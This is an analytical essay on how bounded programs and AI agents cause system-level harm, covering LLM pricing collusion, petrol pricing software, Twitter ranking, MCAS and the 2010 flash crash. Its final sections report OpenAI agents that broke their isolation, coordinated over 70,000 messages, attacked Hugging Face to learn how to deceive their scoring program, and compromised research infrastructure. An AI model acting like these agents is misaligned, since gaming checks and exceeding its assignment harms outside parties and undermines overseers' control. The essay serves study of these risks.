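The main experiment dates from the winter of 2023–24 and used GPT-4, now an old model, but Fish and colleagues have since repeated it with GPT-5.2 and report that the results still hold. They also hold when the firms use different pricing programs, when demand is noisy and when one firm has an advantage, and similar results appear in auctions. The market is still much simpler than a real one. In the main experiment, two firms with the same costs competed for 300 periods, and no other firm could enter to take advantage of the high prices.

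Firms in other simulations found different ways to avoid competing. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models ran firms that sold several products and chose how much of each to supply. The firms divided the market by specialising in different products, even though they couldn't communicate directly. It also describes a 2026 study by Affonso in which sellers and a shopping platform independently learned strategies that together exploited the biases of customers' AI shopping assistants. This left the customers worse off, although there was no agreement for a regulator to find.

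These results suggest that inspecting each program separately may not be enough to make a market safe. Every model in Fish and colleagues' experiment was following a lawful instruction to make money for its firm, so a ban on instructions that mention collusion would not have changed the results. A regulator might do better to examine how the programs respond to each other, for example by simulating a price cut and checking whether competitors punish it.

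### When is a group more than its members?

Two models can keep prices high without forming what we would call a group. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tries to measure whether several language models work together as a larger whole. It uses information theory, the mathematics of how much we can learn about one thing from another.

The basic unit is the *bit*, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose two people each toss a coin, and a lamp lights up if the coins show different sides. If we see only one coin, the lamp still has an even chance of being on, so we have learned nothing about it. If we see both, we know whether the lamp is on, which is one bit of information. This is *synergy*, information that the parts provide together but not separately. If instead both people look at the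 same coin and the lamp lights up for heads, either of them can tell us whether it is on, so their information is *redundant*.

In general, let A and B be the behaviour of two agents now and Y the state of the group later. The information they provide about Y, written I, divides into four parts:

I(A; Y) = R + U_A

I(B; Y) = R + U_B

I(A, B; Y) = R + U_A + U_B + S

R is redundant information, U_A is information only A provides, U_B is information only B provides, and S is synergy. An investigator records many rounds and estimates the three quantities on the left. The three equations have four unknowns, so solving for the parts on the right also requires a rule that defines redundancy, and different rules can give different amounts of synergy. Short records can make synergy appear by chance, so the investigator should compare the result with the same method's result on scrambled data.

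Riedl applied this method to groups of ten models, including GPT-4.1, playing a guessing game. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) summarises the results. The models weren't told how many others were playing or what the others had guessed, only whether the group as a whole was too high or too low. Some groups received no further help, some had a different persona for each member, and some had both personas and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

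Such a group can easily fail, because the models need to work toward the same target while doing different things. Suppose the guesses have to add up to 55 and currently add up to 60. If all ten models lower their guesses by 1, the total drops to 50. They then all raise their guesses by 1, the total returns to 60, and the cycle repeats forever. If five models lower their guesses by 1 and the other five keep theirs, the total reaches 55. But if five lower theirs and five raise theirs, the total stays at 60.

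Groups without personas or the extra instruction showed strong synergy over time but little alignment between members. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted which groups would succeed, but the combination did (estimated interaction 0.24, p = 0.014). Redundancy indicated that members were responding to the same signal, and synergy indicated that they had complementary roles. This is an association, so it doesn't prove that increasing both would make any group more successful.

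The method can reveal coordination that nobody would notice by testing the models individually, but it can't show whether the group has a goal. The lamp with two coins has the maximum possible synergy and no goal. To apply the causal test for agency, researchers could secretly count one model's guess twice and see whether the others compensate.

A group of models can be dangerous without much coordination. People have misused combinations of models that evaluators had judged safe individually, so testing for synergy can't replace testing what the whole system can do.

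### Components that already had an objective

In most of these experiments, the components had an assigned objective. Fish and colleagues told their models to maximise profit, the model on Twitter had to increase engagement, and Riedl's groups had to find a number. We can learn a lot from the results about how an assigned objective can lead to harm, but much less about whether a component without one would be safe.

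Fish and colleagues' market could provide a closer test. The language model would only forecast sales and the competitor's future prices, and an ordinary program would choose the price with the highest forecast profit. Suppose both firms charge 1.92. If the program counts profit over only one period, it cuts the price, because undercutting earns 41 instead of 34. If it counts profit over ten periods and the model correctly forecasts retaliation, it keeps the price at 1.92, because undercutting earns about 242 in total (41 + 9 × 22.3), while keeping the price earns about 337. The firm then behaves much like the ones in the original experiment, even though the model has only made accurate forecasts.

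Such a test would separate the claim that the model is safe by itself from the claim that the whole system is safe. The model might have no goal and be harmless by itself, as Drexler expects, while the firm still overcharges its customers because somebody wrote code that maximises profit. Researchers could replace that code with a fixed markup over cost and see whether prices still drift upwards. If prices did, the cause would have to be elsewhere in the loop.

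The experiment by Krueger and colleagues comes closest to testing a component without goals of its own, because their first program only had to predict two numbers accurately. But a modern language model has learned from many descriptions of people pursuing goals, so nobody can infer its behavior from that of the small program.

Laboratory loops are also short and closed. Simulated readers can't complain to a newspaper, and a simulated firm's customers can't call for an investigation or start a competing business. Some of these responses would stop a harmful loop early. Other processes, such as a company reselecting its software every year for a decade, could make the loop worse than anything that appears in 300 periods.

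## Records of deployed systems

Records of real use cover the regulators, customers and new competitors that simulated markets leave out, but researchers don't decide who uses a program and sometimes can't observe who does. The records bear on the claim that, at scale, components without broad goals produce results nobody chose, and on Branwen's prediction that people would turn their tools into agents.

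### Petrol prices in Germany

Software that sets petrol prices became widely available in Germany in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied how it affected stations' margins, the gap between the retail and wholesale prices of petrol. This was the first study to look across a real market for an effect similar to the one in the simulations described earlier, where pricing programs kept prices high without an agreement.

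Stations don't announce which software they use, so the researchers had to infer it from prices. A shorter article of the same name by two of the researchers (Clark and Ershov, 2023) explains the method. They used four markers: how often a station changes its price in a day, how quickly it responds to competitors, how strongly it reacts to the price of crude oil, and how strongly it reacts to local weather. For each station and marker, they used a statistical test to find the week with the sharpest change in behaviour. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of its four changes fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations met this standard. Some changes would coincide by chance, but those coincidences would be spread over the whole period, and most of the observed ones fell in the summer of 2017.

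A simple comparison of adopters with other stations could still mislead, because an ambitious manager might buy the software and also increase profits in other ways. Assad and colleagues therefore used the share of each brand's stations that had adopted the software. If that share was large, the brand's headquarters had probably encouraged adoption or paid part of the cost, so a station of that brand was more likely to adopt the software, whatever its manager was like. This method works only if headquarters didn't change something else about pricing at the same time. In a 2021 draft, Assad and colleagues got similar results using the quality of local broadband, which the software needs, instead of adoption by the brand.

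On average, adoption raised margins by roughly 15 per cent, but the effect depended on the competition nearby.

| Local market | Effect of adoption on margins |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopted | no increase |
| Two or three stations, only some of which adopted | no increase |
| Two or three stations, all of which adopted | almost 40 per cent higher than where none adopted |

If a station earned 8 cents a litre, a 40 per cent increase would add 3.2 cents a litre, or €1.60 for a 50-litre tank. Some publications, including *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), still cite smaller estimates from a 2020 draft.

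In the table, margins rose when every station in a small market had the software, but not at stations with no competitors or at the only adopter in a town with two stations. Software that merely predicted demand better should have helped those stations too, so the pattern suggests that the programs weakened competition between stations.

Clark and Ershov also report a possible mechanism. Where all the stations had adopted pricing software, a station became more likely to answer a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Suppose two stations each sell 5,000 litres a day at a margin of 10 cents, so each earns €500. One cuts its price by 2 cents for a day. If the other doesn't react until the next morning, the first takes 3,000 litres of its sales and earns €640 (8,000 × €0.08). If the other matches the cut within minutes, the first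 still sells about 5,000 litres and earns only €400, so it has no reason to cut its price again. When wholesale costs fall, neither station passes on the saving, and both margins grow.

This finding follows partly from the method, because a faster response to competitors was one of the markers used to identify adopters. But the method doesn't explain the difference between price cuts and price rises, since a program that simply reacted faster would follow both. In the 2021 draft, margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted the programs. Assad and colleagues interpret the delay as the time the programs needed to learn that undercutting is unprofitable, though managers at competing stations could have been learning the same thing.

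The markers may also misclassify stations. The 2021 draft used three markers instead of four and identified about 30 per cent of stations as adopters, so the choice of markers matters a good deal. Both versions found higher margins only where all the competing stations had adopted, so the result is less likely to depend on one way of classifying stations. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review of the field, rated the 2020 draft as weak evidence for collusion by algorithms.

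### Who wanted the higher margins?

The software's developers say its objective is to maximise profit. The firm that gave it this narrow objective also wanted profit, and neither the firm nor the program needed the further aim of weakening competition. If matching every price cut earned more than ignoring some of them, a program that learned from its sales would keep matching them, and its owner would see only that the station was doing well.

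Somebody may still have planned the result. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by the software suppliers or petrol brands, but they couldn't observe which product each station used. If competing stations all bought from one supplier, its software could have combined their data and coordinated their prices, and the objective would then have been the supplier's. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to take a census of pricing software, which would help to show whether this happened. They also suggest testing programs in simulated markets before use. In most countries, a firm that adopts such software on its own commits no offence, because the authorities look for explicit communication between competitors.

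German regulations also helped create the conditions for this. Since 2013, stations have had to report price changes to a public office in real time so that motorists can find the cheapest petrol. The same data let a pricing program detect a competitor's price cut almost immediately.

Evidence from Sweden is less worrying. *Pricing Algorithms* (Friberg, 2025) uses detailed data on which station used which algorithm and when, so adoption didn't have to be inferred. Only a handful of stations used AI between 2021 and 2023. They changed their prices much more often after adopting it, and their margins were somewhat lower on average, although they charged relatively high prices during the afternoon peak. This fits the German result. With so few stations using AI, most of their competitors didn't use it, and German margins didn't rise in markets like that either.

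Friberg found that programs following fixed rules were far more common than AI. In markets with two stations, algorithms responded to price cuts faster than people did. A rule such as "match any cut within five minutes" neither learns nor predicts what the competitor will do, yet it removes the reward for cutting prices as effectively as a learning algorithm would, so making the component simpler would be a poor remedy.

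Petrol retailers have also coordinated prices deliberately, without relying on an algorithm to do it. UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* describes research on Melbourne, where major retailers used a private data-sharing platform to negotiate coordinated prices and raised market margins by about 30 per cent. The German increase is of a similar size, so customers may pay much the same whether firms plan to coordinate or their programs begin to do so without a plan. A regulator who wants to stop the coordination needs to know which has happened, because a fine can deter managers who plan it but doesn't help honest managers work out what to change.

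### Twitter's ranking

Social media companies usually rank posts by *engagement*, the clicks, shares and likes they expect each post to receive. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment comparing Twitter's engagement ranking with a feed that shows the newest posts first. The researchers registered their plan in advance, so they could not choose their measures after seeing the results. Pandey and Milli, who both worked on the study, add that the team needed no cooperation from Twitter.

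Compared with the chronological feed, Twitter's ranking showed users more emotionally charged posts and more posts hostile to their authors' political opponents. Users said these posts made them feel worse about their own political opponents. They also didn't prefer the political posts the ranking chose, so by their own account it wasn't giving them what they wanted.

A ranking program can do this without measuring hostility. Suppose 100 people see an insulting post about a politician, and 12 reply or share it while 30 say they want more posts like it. Another 100 see an explanation of a new tax, and 5 reply or share it while 60 say they want more. A program that ranks by engagement puts the insult first, and one that ranks by stated preference puts the explanation first. Both rankings depend on how people react to the posts.

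The causal test for agency helps to show that the program selects for engagement and that hostility is a by-product. If users began to ignore insults and share explanations, a program that maximised engagement would promote the explanations. The firm chose engagement for a commercial reason. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) explains that most platforms earn their money from advertising and need people to see as many advertisements as possible. The program's narrow objective was engagement and the company's broader one was advertising revenue, and neither had to include making users dislike each other.

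Milli and colleagues also examined a ranking based on what users said they wanted. It contained fewer angry, partisan and hostile posts, but using this better measure of what users want might reinforce echo chambers, in which people mostly meet opinions they already hold. That could happen if users ask for fewer posts from the other side, including polite ones.

The experiment measured which posts the program selected, but not whether reading them for months made users more hostile, which is the effect the simulated recommenders had on their readers. The chronological feed isn't neutral either, because someone who posts fifty times a day takes up more of it than someone who posts once.

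In a newer experiment, researchers changed the ranking itself. Northwestern University (2026) describes how they compared an engagement feed, a chronological feed and a third that gave less prominence to the most prolific users and to posts likely to be toxic, and more to posts likely to start a constructive conversation. Over two months they analysed roughly 20 million posts and surveyed participants every week. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic posts, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before. Its ranking program was no less capable than one that ranked by engagement, and no closer to having goals of its own. The researchers had changed what it ranked for, which on a commercial platform is the company's decision.

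In both the petrol station and Twitter cases, a firm gave a program one narrow measure to optimize, and the program's success harmed people whose interests the measure didn't count. Neither program, then, was a component without an objective. The cases support the worry that bounded components can do damage at scale. They are weak evidence for the stronger claim that large systems acquire purposes nobody gave them, because the damage came from objectives that somebody had written down and could rewrite.

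### From advice to action

Pricing software can serve as an adviser, with a person approving each price, but according to Clark and Ershov, its developers said that a large majority of adopters let it run without human intervention. This fits Branwen's argument that people are too slow to stay in the loop, because petrol prices can change several times a day. However, the developers had an interest in making their product sound trustworthy, and they did not describe the stations that kept a person in charge. Reluctance to rely on a program's decisions, known as *algorithm aversion*, is also well documented. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm* (2025), an experiment in which people could decide whether to adopt a pricing program, found only limited evidence that such programs encourage collusion.

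Language models offer the same choice in many other kinds of work, where people can hand over a whole task or work through it with the model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in September 2025 that 77 per cent of business uses of its API showed patterns of automation, in which the user hands over the whole task, compared with about 50 per cent of uses on its website, Claude.ai. An API lets a customer's program send requests to the model without a person typing them.

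Anthropic reported that by January 2026 collaboration had grown to just over half of conversations on Claude.ai, while automated use still dominated the API. People who could choose between collaborating and delegating were therefore not steadily moving toward delegation. But the two channels are used for different work. Someone who opens a chat window often wants to discuss a draft or learn something, while a company that connects a model to its own software has usually decided beforehand not to have a person read each answer.

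Work can be fully automated without the model acting as an agent. If a publisher sends 10,000 product descriptions through the API for translation, the work is completely automated, but each request is a bounded task and the model chooses nothing for its effect on the world. This is the sort of service Drexler described in 2019. A program that receives a budget and instructions to increase sales would also count as automation. The 77 per cent could be any mixture of these two kinds, so it doesn't show whether Drexler's expectations or Branwen's were more accurate.

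Surveys that ask specifically about AI agents are more relevant. *The state of AI in 2026*, a report by the consulting firm McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that 40 per cent of respondents from organisations with annual revenues above $1 billion said they were scaling agents, meaning that they had moved beyond trials, up from 27 per cent the year before. Among smaller organisations, the figure stayed at 22 per cent.

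The survey drew 1,719 responses from 97 nations in May and June 2026, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. About 36 per cent of respondents, or roughly 620 people, worked for the large organisations. In a random sample of that size, chance would move a figure of 40 per cent by about four points either way, so it is unlikely to explain a 13-point rise. A change in who answered is a more serious possibility, because managers who are proud of their agents may be more likely to fill in a questionnaire about them.

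Within organisations, the spread was still narrow. Of all respondents, 12 per cent were scaling agents in IT, 11 per cent in knowledge management, 10 per cent in software engineering and 3 per cent in manufacturing. The headline figure includes organisations with agents in only one department. It also doesn't account for what agents may do without permission, so an organisation whose agent drafts replies for an employee to send counts the same as one whose agent issues refunds by itself.

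### How much do people still do?

AI companies are the most likely places to find agents with long tasks and few restrictions, because their staff build the agents and have early access to them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, total agent running time had been lower than human working time. The median researcher's agent use would have cost more than $600 a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

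These figures measure how long agents ran and how much computing they used, which can grow much faster than what the agents achieve. If a researcher starts four agents on the same bug for an eight-hour day and keeps the best repair, she has used four agent-workdays and fixed one bug. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets the 3.1 figure as the amount of work OpenAI hands to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace. It describes the agents doing bounded pieces of work while people decide what needs doing.

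OpenAI's data on human help are more useful for judging agency. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Longer tasks needed more steering. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but an automated agent judged which tasks had succeeded, and the analysis left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. The intervention figure also combines cases where a researcher rescued a failing agent with cases where she changed her mind about what she wanted.

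The division of labour roughly matches Drexler's open agency model. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and OpenAI says that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy systems. Within a task, though, the agents had considerable freedom. They wrote code, monitored experiments and found faults in the company's infrastructure, and one team stopped holding its sessions to help colleagues with such problems. Branwen was right that people would use models to act as well as advise, but so far there is much less evidence that those agents choose their own projects.

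OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI judged the intern by the company's own metrics. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

Outsiders can't recompute OpenAI's figures, because the sessions behind them are private, but they can sometimes review a company's reasoning. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 claims about the risks of automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites earlier METR research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like the one Anthropic had used. The reviewers also thought Anthropic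 had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. Public tests show a good deal about what AI systems can do but not how much the systems speed up AI development, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges.

### Pressure and necessity

Rising adoption is good evidence that companies expect agents to be profitable, but it is less certain that they are. ITPro reports that 37 per cent of respondents in the McKinsey survey saw some effect of AI on earnings, the same share as a year earlier, although more organisations were scaling the technology. The benefits may take time to arrive, or competitors may be passing them on to customers. Some firms may also have adopted agents because their competitors had, in which case the pressure to adopt would be real even where the advantage was small.

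None of these figures measures what a firm would lose by refusing to use agents. The surveys count the firms that chose agents, but they don't track similar firms that didn't.

OpenAI's records provide limited evidence of what happens when a company restrains its own agents. After discovering in July 2026 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down part of its training system, restored it with tighter controls and paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In August it restricted work on Astra, a model that it thought might have critical cyber capabilities. Computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent in the following week, but an increase for other models offset about 85 per cent of that reduction. The company could evidently do without its preferred system for a while, but limiting one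 model did little to reduce the total amount of training.

A better test would compare firms that face different rules for reasons unrelated to their own plans. If one country required a person to approve every automated loan and a similar neighbour didn't, researchers could track costs, errors and market shares in both. Assad and colleagues took a similar approach when they used decisions at a brand's headquarters to study its stations. Researchers would also need to record how long each approval took and how often the person refused, to see whether approval had become a formality.

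## Accident investigations

The surveys and price records in the last section cover thousands of organisations but contain little about what happened inside any one of them. Accident investigators instead reconstruct a single failure, sometimes second by second, from flight recorders, trading logs and messages. They can therefore establish whether a system caused serious harm even though none of its parts had a harmful goal.

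In 2004 Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a theory of accidents called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a property of the whole system. Whether a valve is safe, for example, depends on the plant around it and the people who open and close it, so engineers can't tell by examining only the valve. Before STAMP, engineers had usually explained an accident as a chain of failures, such as a corroded pipe that leaks and a spark that ignites the gas, and tried to prevent the next one by making the parts more reliable.

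One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most probable explanation is that the legs jolted as they unfolded during the descent, and the software treated the resulting sensor signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. Each part met its specification, but nobody had told the programmers to expect the jolt.

STAMP describes such cases in terms of a *controller* that acts on a *controlled process*, receives *feedback* about it, and relies on a *process model*, its assumptions about the state of the process and how it will respond. In the shop from the first section, the ordering program is the controller and the stock is the controlled process. The sales record is the feedback, and the process model is the assumption that sales equal demand, which is false whenever the shelf is empty.

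A controller can cause an accident by failing to act, taking a harmful action, acting too early or too late, or stopping too soon or continuing too long. Control also happens at several levels. Pilots control an aircraft, an airline controls its pilots through training and procedures, and a regulator sets rules for the airline and the manufacturer. Each level needs accurate feedback from the one below.

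Investigators can describe almost any accident afterwards as a failure of control, so doing so doesn't prove the theory right. The theory is useful because it directs them to connections they would miss if they only looked for broken parts.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those of earlier 737s, which made its nose rise more readily at a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing wanted the MAX to handle like its predecessors, so it added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowered the nose by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

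MCAS followed a short rule. If a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the measured angle of attack passed a limit, MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down for up to about nine seconds. The pilot could interrupt and reverse this with a switch on the control column. Five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS started again if the reading was still too high.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them at a time. On 29 October 2018, the one it was using on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. More than 20 times, MCAS lowered the nose and the captain raised it again. He then handed control to the first officer, who pressed the switch more briefly. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, MCAS acted on another false reading aboard an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people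 died.

The length of the presses matters because the errors add up. Suppose MCAS turns the stabiliser 2.5 degrees each time. A pilot who always restores 2.5 degrees makes no progress but keeps the aircraft level. A pilot who restores only 1.5 degrees loses one degree each round, so after four rounds the stabiliser is four degrees out of place.

The Lion Air pilots must have felt they were struggling with an opponent. DW's *Crashed Lion Air plane not airworthy* (2018) reports that flight recorder data showed them fighting to control the aircraft while the system kept pushing the nose down. The forum essay *Boeing 737 MAX MCAS as an agent corrigibility failure* argues that MCAS lacked *corrigibility*, an agent's readiness to let people correct it, because it fought the pilots for control in order to reach its goal. The essay concedes that calling MCAS a specialised AI is a bit of a stretch,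 and that MCAS probably wouldn't have resisted a software update.

The concession should go further, because MCAS could not resist anything. Like the thermostat, it fails both tests for agency. One simple rule explains everything it did, and it would have kept sending the same command even if a mechanic had rewired the stabiliser's motor so that the command raised the nose. The day before the crash, another crew faced the same faulty sensor and the same repeated commands, but switched off the motor that turned the stabiliser. An opponent who wanted the nose down would have looked for another way to lower it, but MCAS had none, and the crew flew on to Jakarta.

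The Ethiopian crew also switched off the stabiliser motor, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser by hand. When they switched the motor back on to move it, MCAS lowered the nose again. A system without goals can therefore be very hard to stop because of how fast the process it controls is moving when somebody tries.

In STAMP's terms, the software's process model contained a false angle of attack, and the software never compared that angle with the second sensor's reading. Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, found that the people involved also lacked information. According to a summary of KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), the previous crew left an incomplete record of the defect, so nobody repaired it. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* quotes two of the final report's nine contributing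 factors: the reliance on a single sensor, and the failure to record in the aircraft's log the continuous stall warning and the emergency checklist the earlier crew had used. The pilots of Flight 610 therefore had no record of how the earlier crew had handled the same problem.

Boeing's process model was also wrong. The company had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement and switch off the motor, yet it hadn't told them that MCAS existed. DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that the investigators blamed a combination of mechanical problems, design problems and inadequate pilot training.

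The forum essay *A real life example of an aligned system killing hundreds* concludes from the crashes that an aligned AI isn't necessarily safe. The word "aligned" fits MCAS only loosely, because the software just compared a number with a limit. But the essay is right that the designers meant MCAS to help and that this didn't make it safe. Boeing kept the purpose of MCAS and changed its connections and authority. The revised software compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and can no longer overpower a pilot who pulls back on the control column.

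A sensor broke in this case, so it only partly illustrates Leveson's claim that harm can occur when every part works. An event in the stock market is a better example.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour. The staffs of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated for almost five months. Their report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), traces the collapse to a sale of E-mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index.

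A large investment company wanted to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It left the sale to a program set to make up 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The company had earlier sold 75,000 contracts using a mixture of manual trading and programs that took account of price and time as well as volume. That sale took more than five hours, while the one in May took 20 minutes.

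| Time in New York | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The program starts selling in a market that is already nervous |
| until about 2:41 | High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within moments, build up about 3,300 contracts |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | They sell about 2,000 of these quickly, while trading nearly 140,000 in all |
| 2:45:28 | Buyers' waiting orders fall below 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level, and the exchange automatically pauses trading |
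| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price of the E-mini steadies |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds take place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40 |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is back almost to its level before the fall |

The day after the report came out, the economist Donald Marron published a blog post, *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010). He calls the mechanism positive feedback because the program's sales increased trading volume, and the higher volume made the program sell faster. High-frequency traders made this worse by passing the same contracts back and forth, which added to the volume but brought in no buyers who wanted to keep the contracts.

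A little algebra shows how much this matters. Let B be the number of contracts that other people would trade each minute anyway, and let k be the number of trades that follow from each contract the program sells, including the sale itself. If the resales happen within the same minute, the volume V in minute t is

Vₜ = B + 0.09k × Vₜ₋₁

If 0.09k is less than 1, the volume settles at B/(1 − 0.09k). Suppose B is 10,000. If every buyer keeps the contract, k is 1 and the volume settles at about 10,990. The program then sells about 990 contracts a minute and takes 76 minutes to sell 75,000. If each contract changes hands six times, the program sells about 1,960 a minute and takes 38 minutes. At twelve times, 0.09k is 1.08, so the volume grows every minute and never settles. The figures are invented, but they show that the program's speed depended on how often other traders resold its contracts,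 which its designers didn't control.

The program followed its instructions exactly. In STAMP's terms, its feedback was the volume of trading, and the process model behind the 9 per cent rule was that high volume means plenty of willing buyers. The regulators' staff point out that this is unreliable, particularly when prices are moving sharply. The company sold billions of dollars' worth of contracts into a collapse that its program had helped to cause, so it did not gain from the result, unlike petrol stations whose pricing software weakens competition.

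### The dispute over 2010

How much the program contributed is still disputed. The day after publication, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was no single culprit. Bad economic news from Europe had unsettled the markets all day, and buyers were becoming scarce before the program made its largest sales.

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before it. They found that high-frequency traders adjusted their holdings to price changes in the same way during the crash as on calmer days, while slower market makers changed their behaviour. Together, these intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts, while 75,000 were for sale. The programs that many people blamed had therefore not malfunctioned. They had always kept their holdings small, but nobody noticed this limit until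 someone had far more to sell.

This supports the official account but doesn't independently confirm it. The official report relied partly on an early version of the same analysis, whose four authors had all worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

Other researchers dispute the sequence of events. The data company Nanex argued, in an analysis mentioned by Kirilenko and colleagues, that the seller never placed orders that would execute immediately at the available price. If so, the program waited for buyers instead of pushing the price down. Menkveld and Yueshen studied the seller's orders and found that about half were placed to wait for buyers and half to execute immediately.

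Menkveld and Yueshen put more weight on the connections between markets. Normally, traders who see a contract selling for less in one market buy it there and sell an equivalent in another, which spreads the selling pressure between them. Their paper, also called *The Flash Crash*, offers what they call suggestive evidence that this trading broke down, leaving the seller with only the buyers in its own market, at great cost. INSEAD Knowledge adds that the shares whose prices first diverged between trading venues were the first to crash.

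In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working in London, with placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, and he pleaded guilty the following year. He deliberately manipulated the market, but that doesn't establish that his orders caused the crash, which also depended on a shortage of buyers and a large real sale.

These accounts disagree about which connection mattered most, so the case offers little evidence about which rule a regulator should have changed. None of them includes a program with the goal of causing a crash, which makes the case solid evidence that ordinary programs can cause one together. The exchange's five-second pause stopped the E-mini's fall without anyone needing to settle the cause first. Individual shares had no such pause at the time, and many kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover.

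### Agents that should have been separate

Unlike MCAS and the selling program, the agents in the third case chose their actions for their expected results. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software, and some of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine what the agents had done.

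OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep each one isolated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them had discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within five days. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

Most of the agents that began looking for a way to cheat had received impossible tasks by mistake. They could pass only by deceiving the program that scored them, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. Many recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and joined it anyway. At least one refused because it judged the activity malicious.

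METR describes an organisation with a division of labour. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the message board while it was active. Investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work from it, directly or through other agents. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments so that the rest could learn from the results. Groups also agreed on signals for pausing or vetoing work. Such an organisation is much closer to List and Pettit's idea of a group agent than the stock market is.

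Separation matters so much because agents that communicate can share rare discoveries. Suppose each agent has a one in 1,000 chance of making a certain discovery. Among 1,200 agents, the chance that at least one makes it is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70 per cent, and if they can communicate, all of them then have it. For a plan that needs two such discoveries, the chance rises from one in a million for an isolated agent to about 49 per cent for the communicating group, so a test of any single agent would have missed most of what the group could do.

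OpenAI and its agents both had faulty process models. OpenAI assumed that its agents couldn't reach each other, which made it reasonable to assess them one at a time. The agents assumed that the scoring program would check how they had arrived at their answers and reject any shortcut. Much of their effort, including the attack, went into getting round that check, which, as METR understands it, OpenAI had never built.

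The incident is weak evidence that components without goals turn into agents, because OpenAI had trained these models to pursue tasks persistently and had given each a target to reach. Together they raised a score while causing harm elsewhere, as single models do in in-context reward hacking. The assumption that the components would stay separate failed, and Drexler's conditions for preventing collusion depend on it. The agents also shared an objective, which he had warned makes collusion easier.

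The incident is much stronger evidence against relying on bounded tasks. Each agent had one program to exploit, yet hundreds attacked a company that had nothing to do with their assignment. The narrow task didn't restrict how they pursued it. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called it a major warning shot. A reader replied that the agents may have been trying so hard to finish the task that communicating and hiding information became useful. That would be instrumental convergence on a small scale, and it requires no goal beyond passing a test.

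### How far the investigators could see

Air accident investigators have legal powers and the support of international rules. For example, Australia's transport safety bureau (ATSB) took part in an Indonesian investigation under an annex to the convention on civil aviation, according to its page *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. METR's team had access because OpenAI invited it in. The team worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from its report, though METR believes the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions.

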